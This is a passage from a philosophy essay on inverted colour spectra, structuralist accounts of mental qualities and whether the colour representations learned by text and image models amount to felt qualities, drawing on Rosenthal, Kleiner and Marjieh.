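Red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta can be spaced evenly around a circle. Turning the circle halfway swaps red with cyan, yellow with blue and green with magenta, but keeps the distances between the hues the same. Someone born with their sensations swapped in this way would compare and sort the six hues just as everyone else does. *How to think about mental qualities* (2010) describes the common view that such a swap is at least conceivable and that nobody could detect it. If it is possible, there is more to a quality than its relations to other qualities, because the swap changes the qualities without changing those relations.

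Structuralists can reply that real colour space is not symmetrical. On a standard computer screen, pure yellow has a CIELAB lightness of about 97 out of 100, while pure blue has about 32. A person whose sensations of yellow and blue were swapped would say that yellow was darker, which would reveal the swap. The bunched greens are another irregularity, at least in that model. The matching experiment is better evidence because, as with text vectors, matching without labels works only if the space is irregular.

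This is a good reply to the idea that colours could change places with each other, but it doesn't rule out replacing all of them at once with different qualities that have the same relations, or with nothing felt at all. The irregularity it relies on also weakens Kleiner's defence of structuralism against Newman, as Kleiner himself points out. If a structure's relations single out every member, the only rearrangement that preserves those relations is to leave everything where it is. This is true of every structure that is irregular enough, so his test can't be used to distinguish between such structures.

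### Knowing about red and seeing red

People blind from birth can have a rich understanding of colour words, according to research that Marjieh and colleagues cite. They may know that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen these colours. Such a person represents relations among felt qualities but presumably doesn't experience those qualities. A model that has learned about colour only from text is at best in the same position.

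Rosenthal's version of quality-space theory answers this with a requirement about use. For him, the quality of seeing red is the property that enables a perceiver to pick out red things. Knowing where "red" lies among other colour words doesn't enable anyone to do that. An image model comes closer, since different colours in a picture produce different vectors and later layers can respond to the difference. But a machine that removes green tomatoes from a conveyor belt also discriminates colours, so discrimination alone seems too easy a test.

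Even if an image model did have qualities in Rosenthal's sense, it might not feel anything. Berger and Brown explain in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that his theory of mental qualities is independent of his theory of consciousness, which holds that a state is conscious only if one has a suitable thought about being in it. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal describes the more popular view that mental qualities can't occur without consciousness. On that view, we would have to know whether an image model was conscious before we could say that its colour vectors were qualities. Neither view lets us conclude from the geometry of the vectors that the model has experiences.

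The experiments show that networks can represent how colours, and to some extent sounds and tastes, relate to one another. This is not a reason to attribute felt quality to distributed codes in particular, because a much simpler code can represent many of the same relations. CIELAB, for example, describes each colour with three numbers, each of which has a stable meaning. If encoding the structure of colour were enough for felt quality, a spreadsheet of CIELAB coordinates would have it too.
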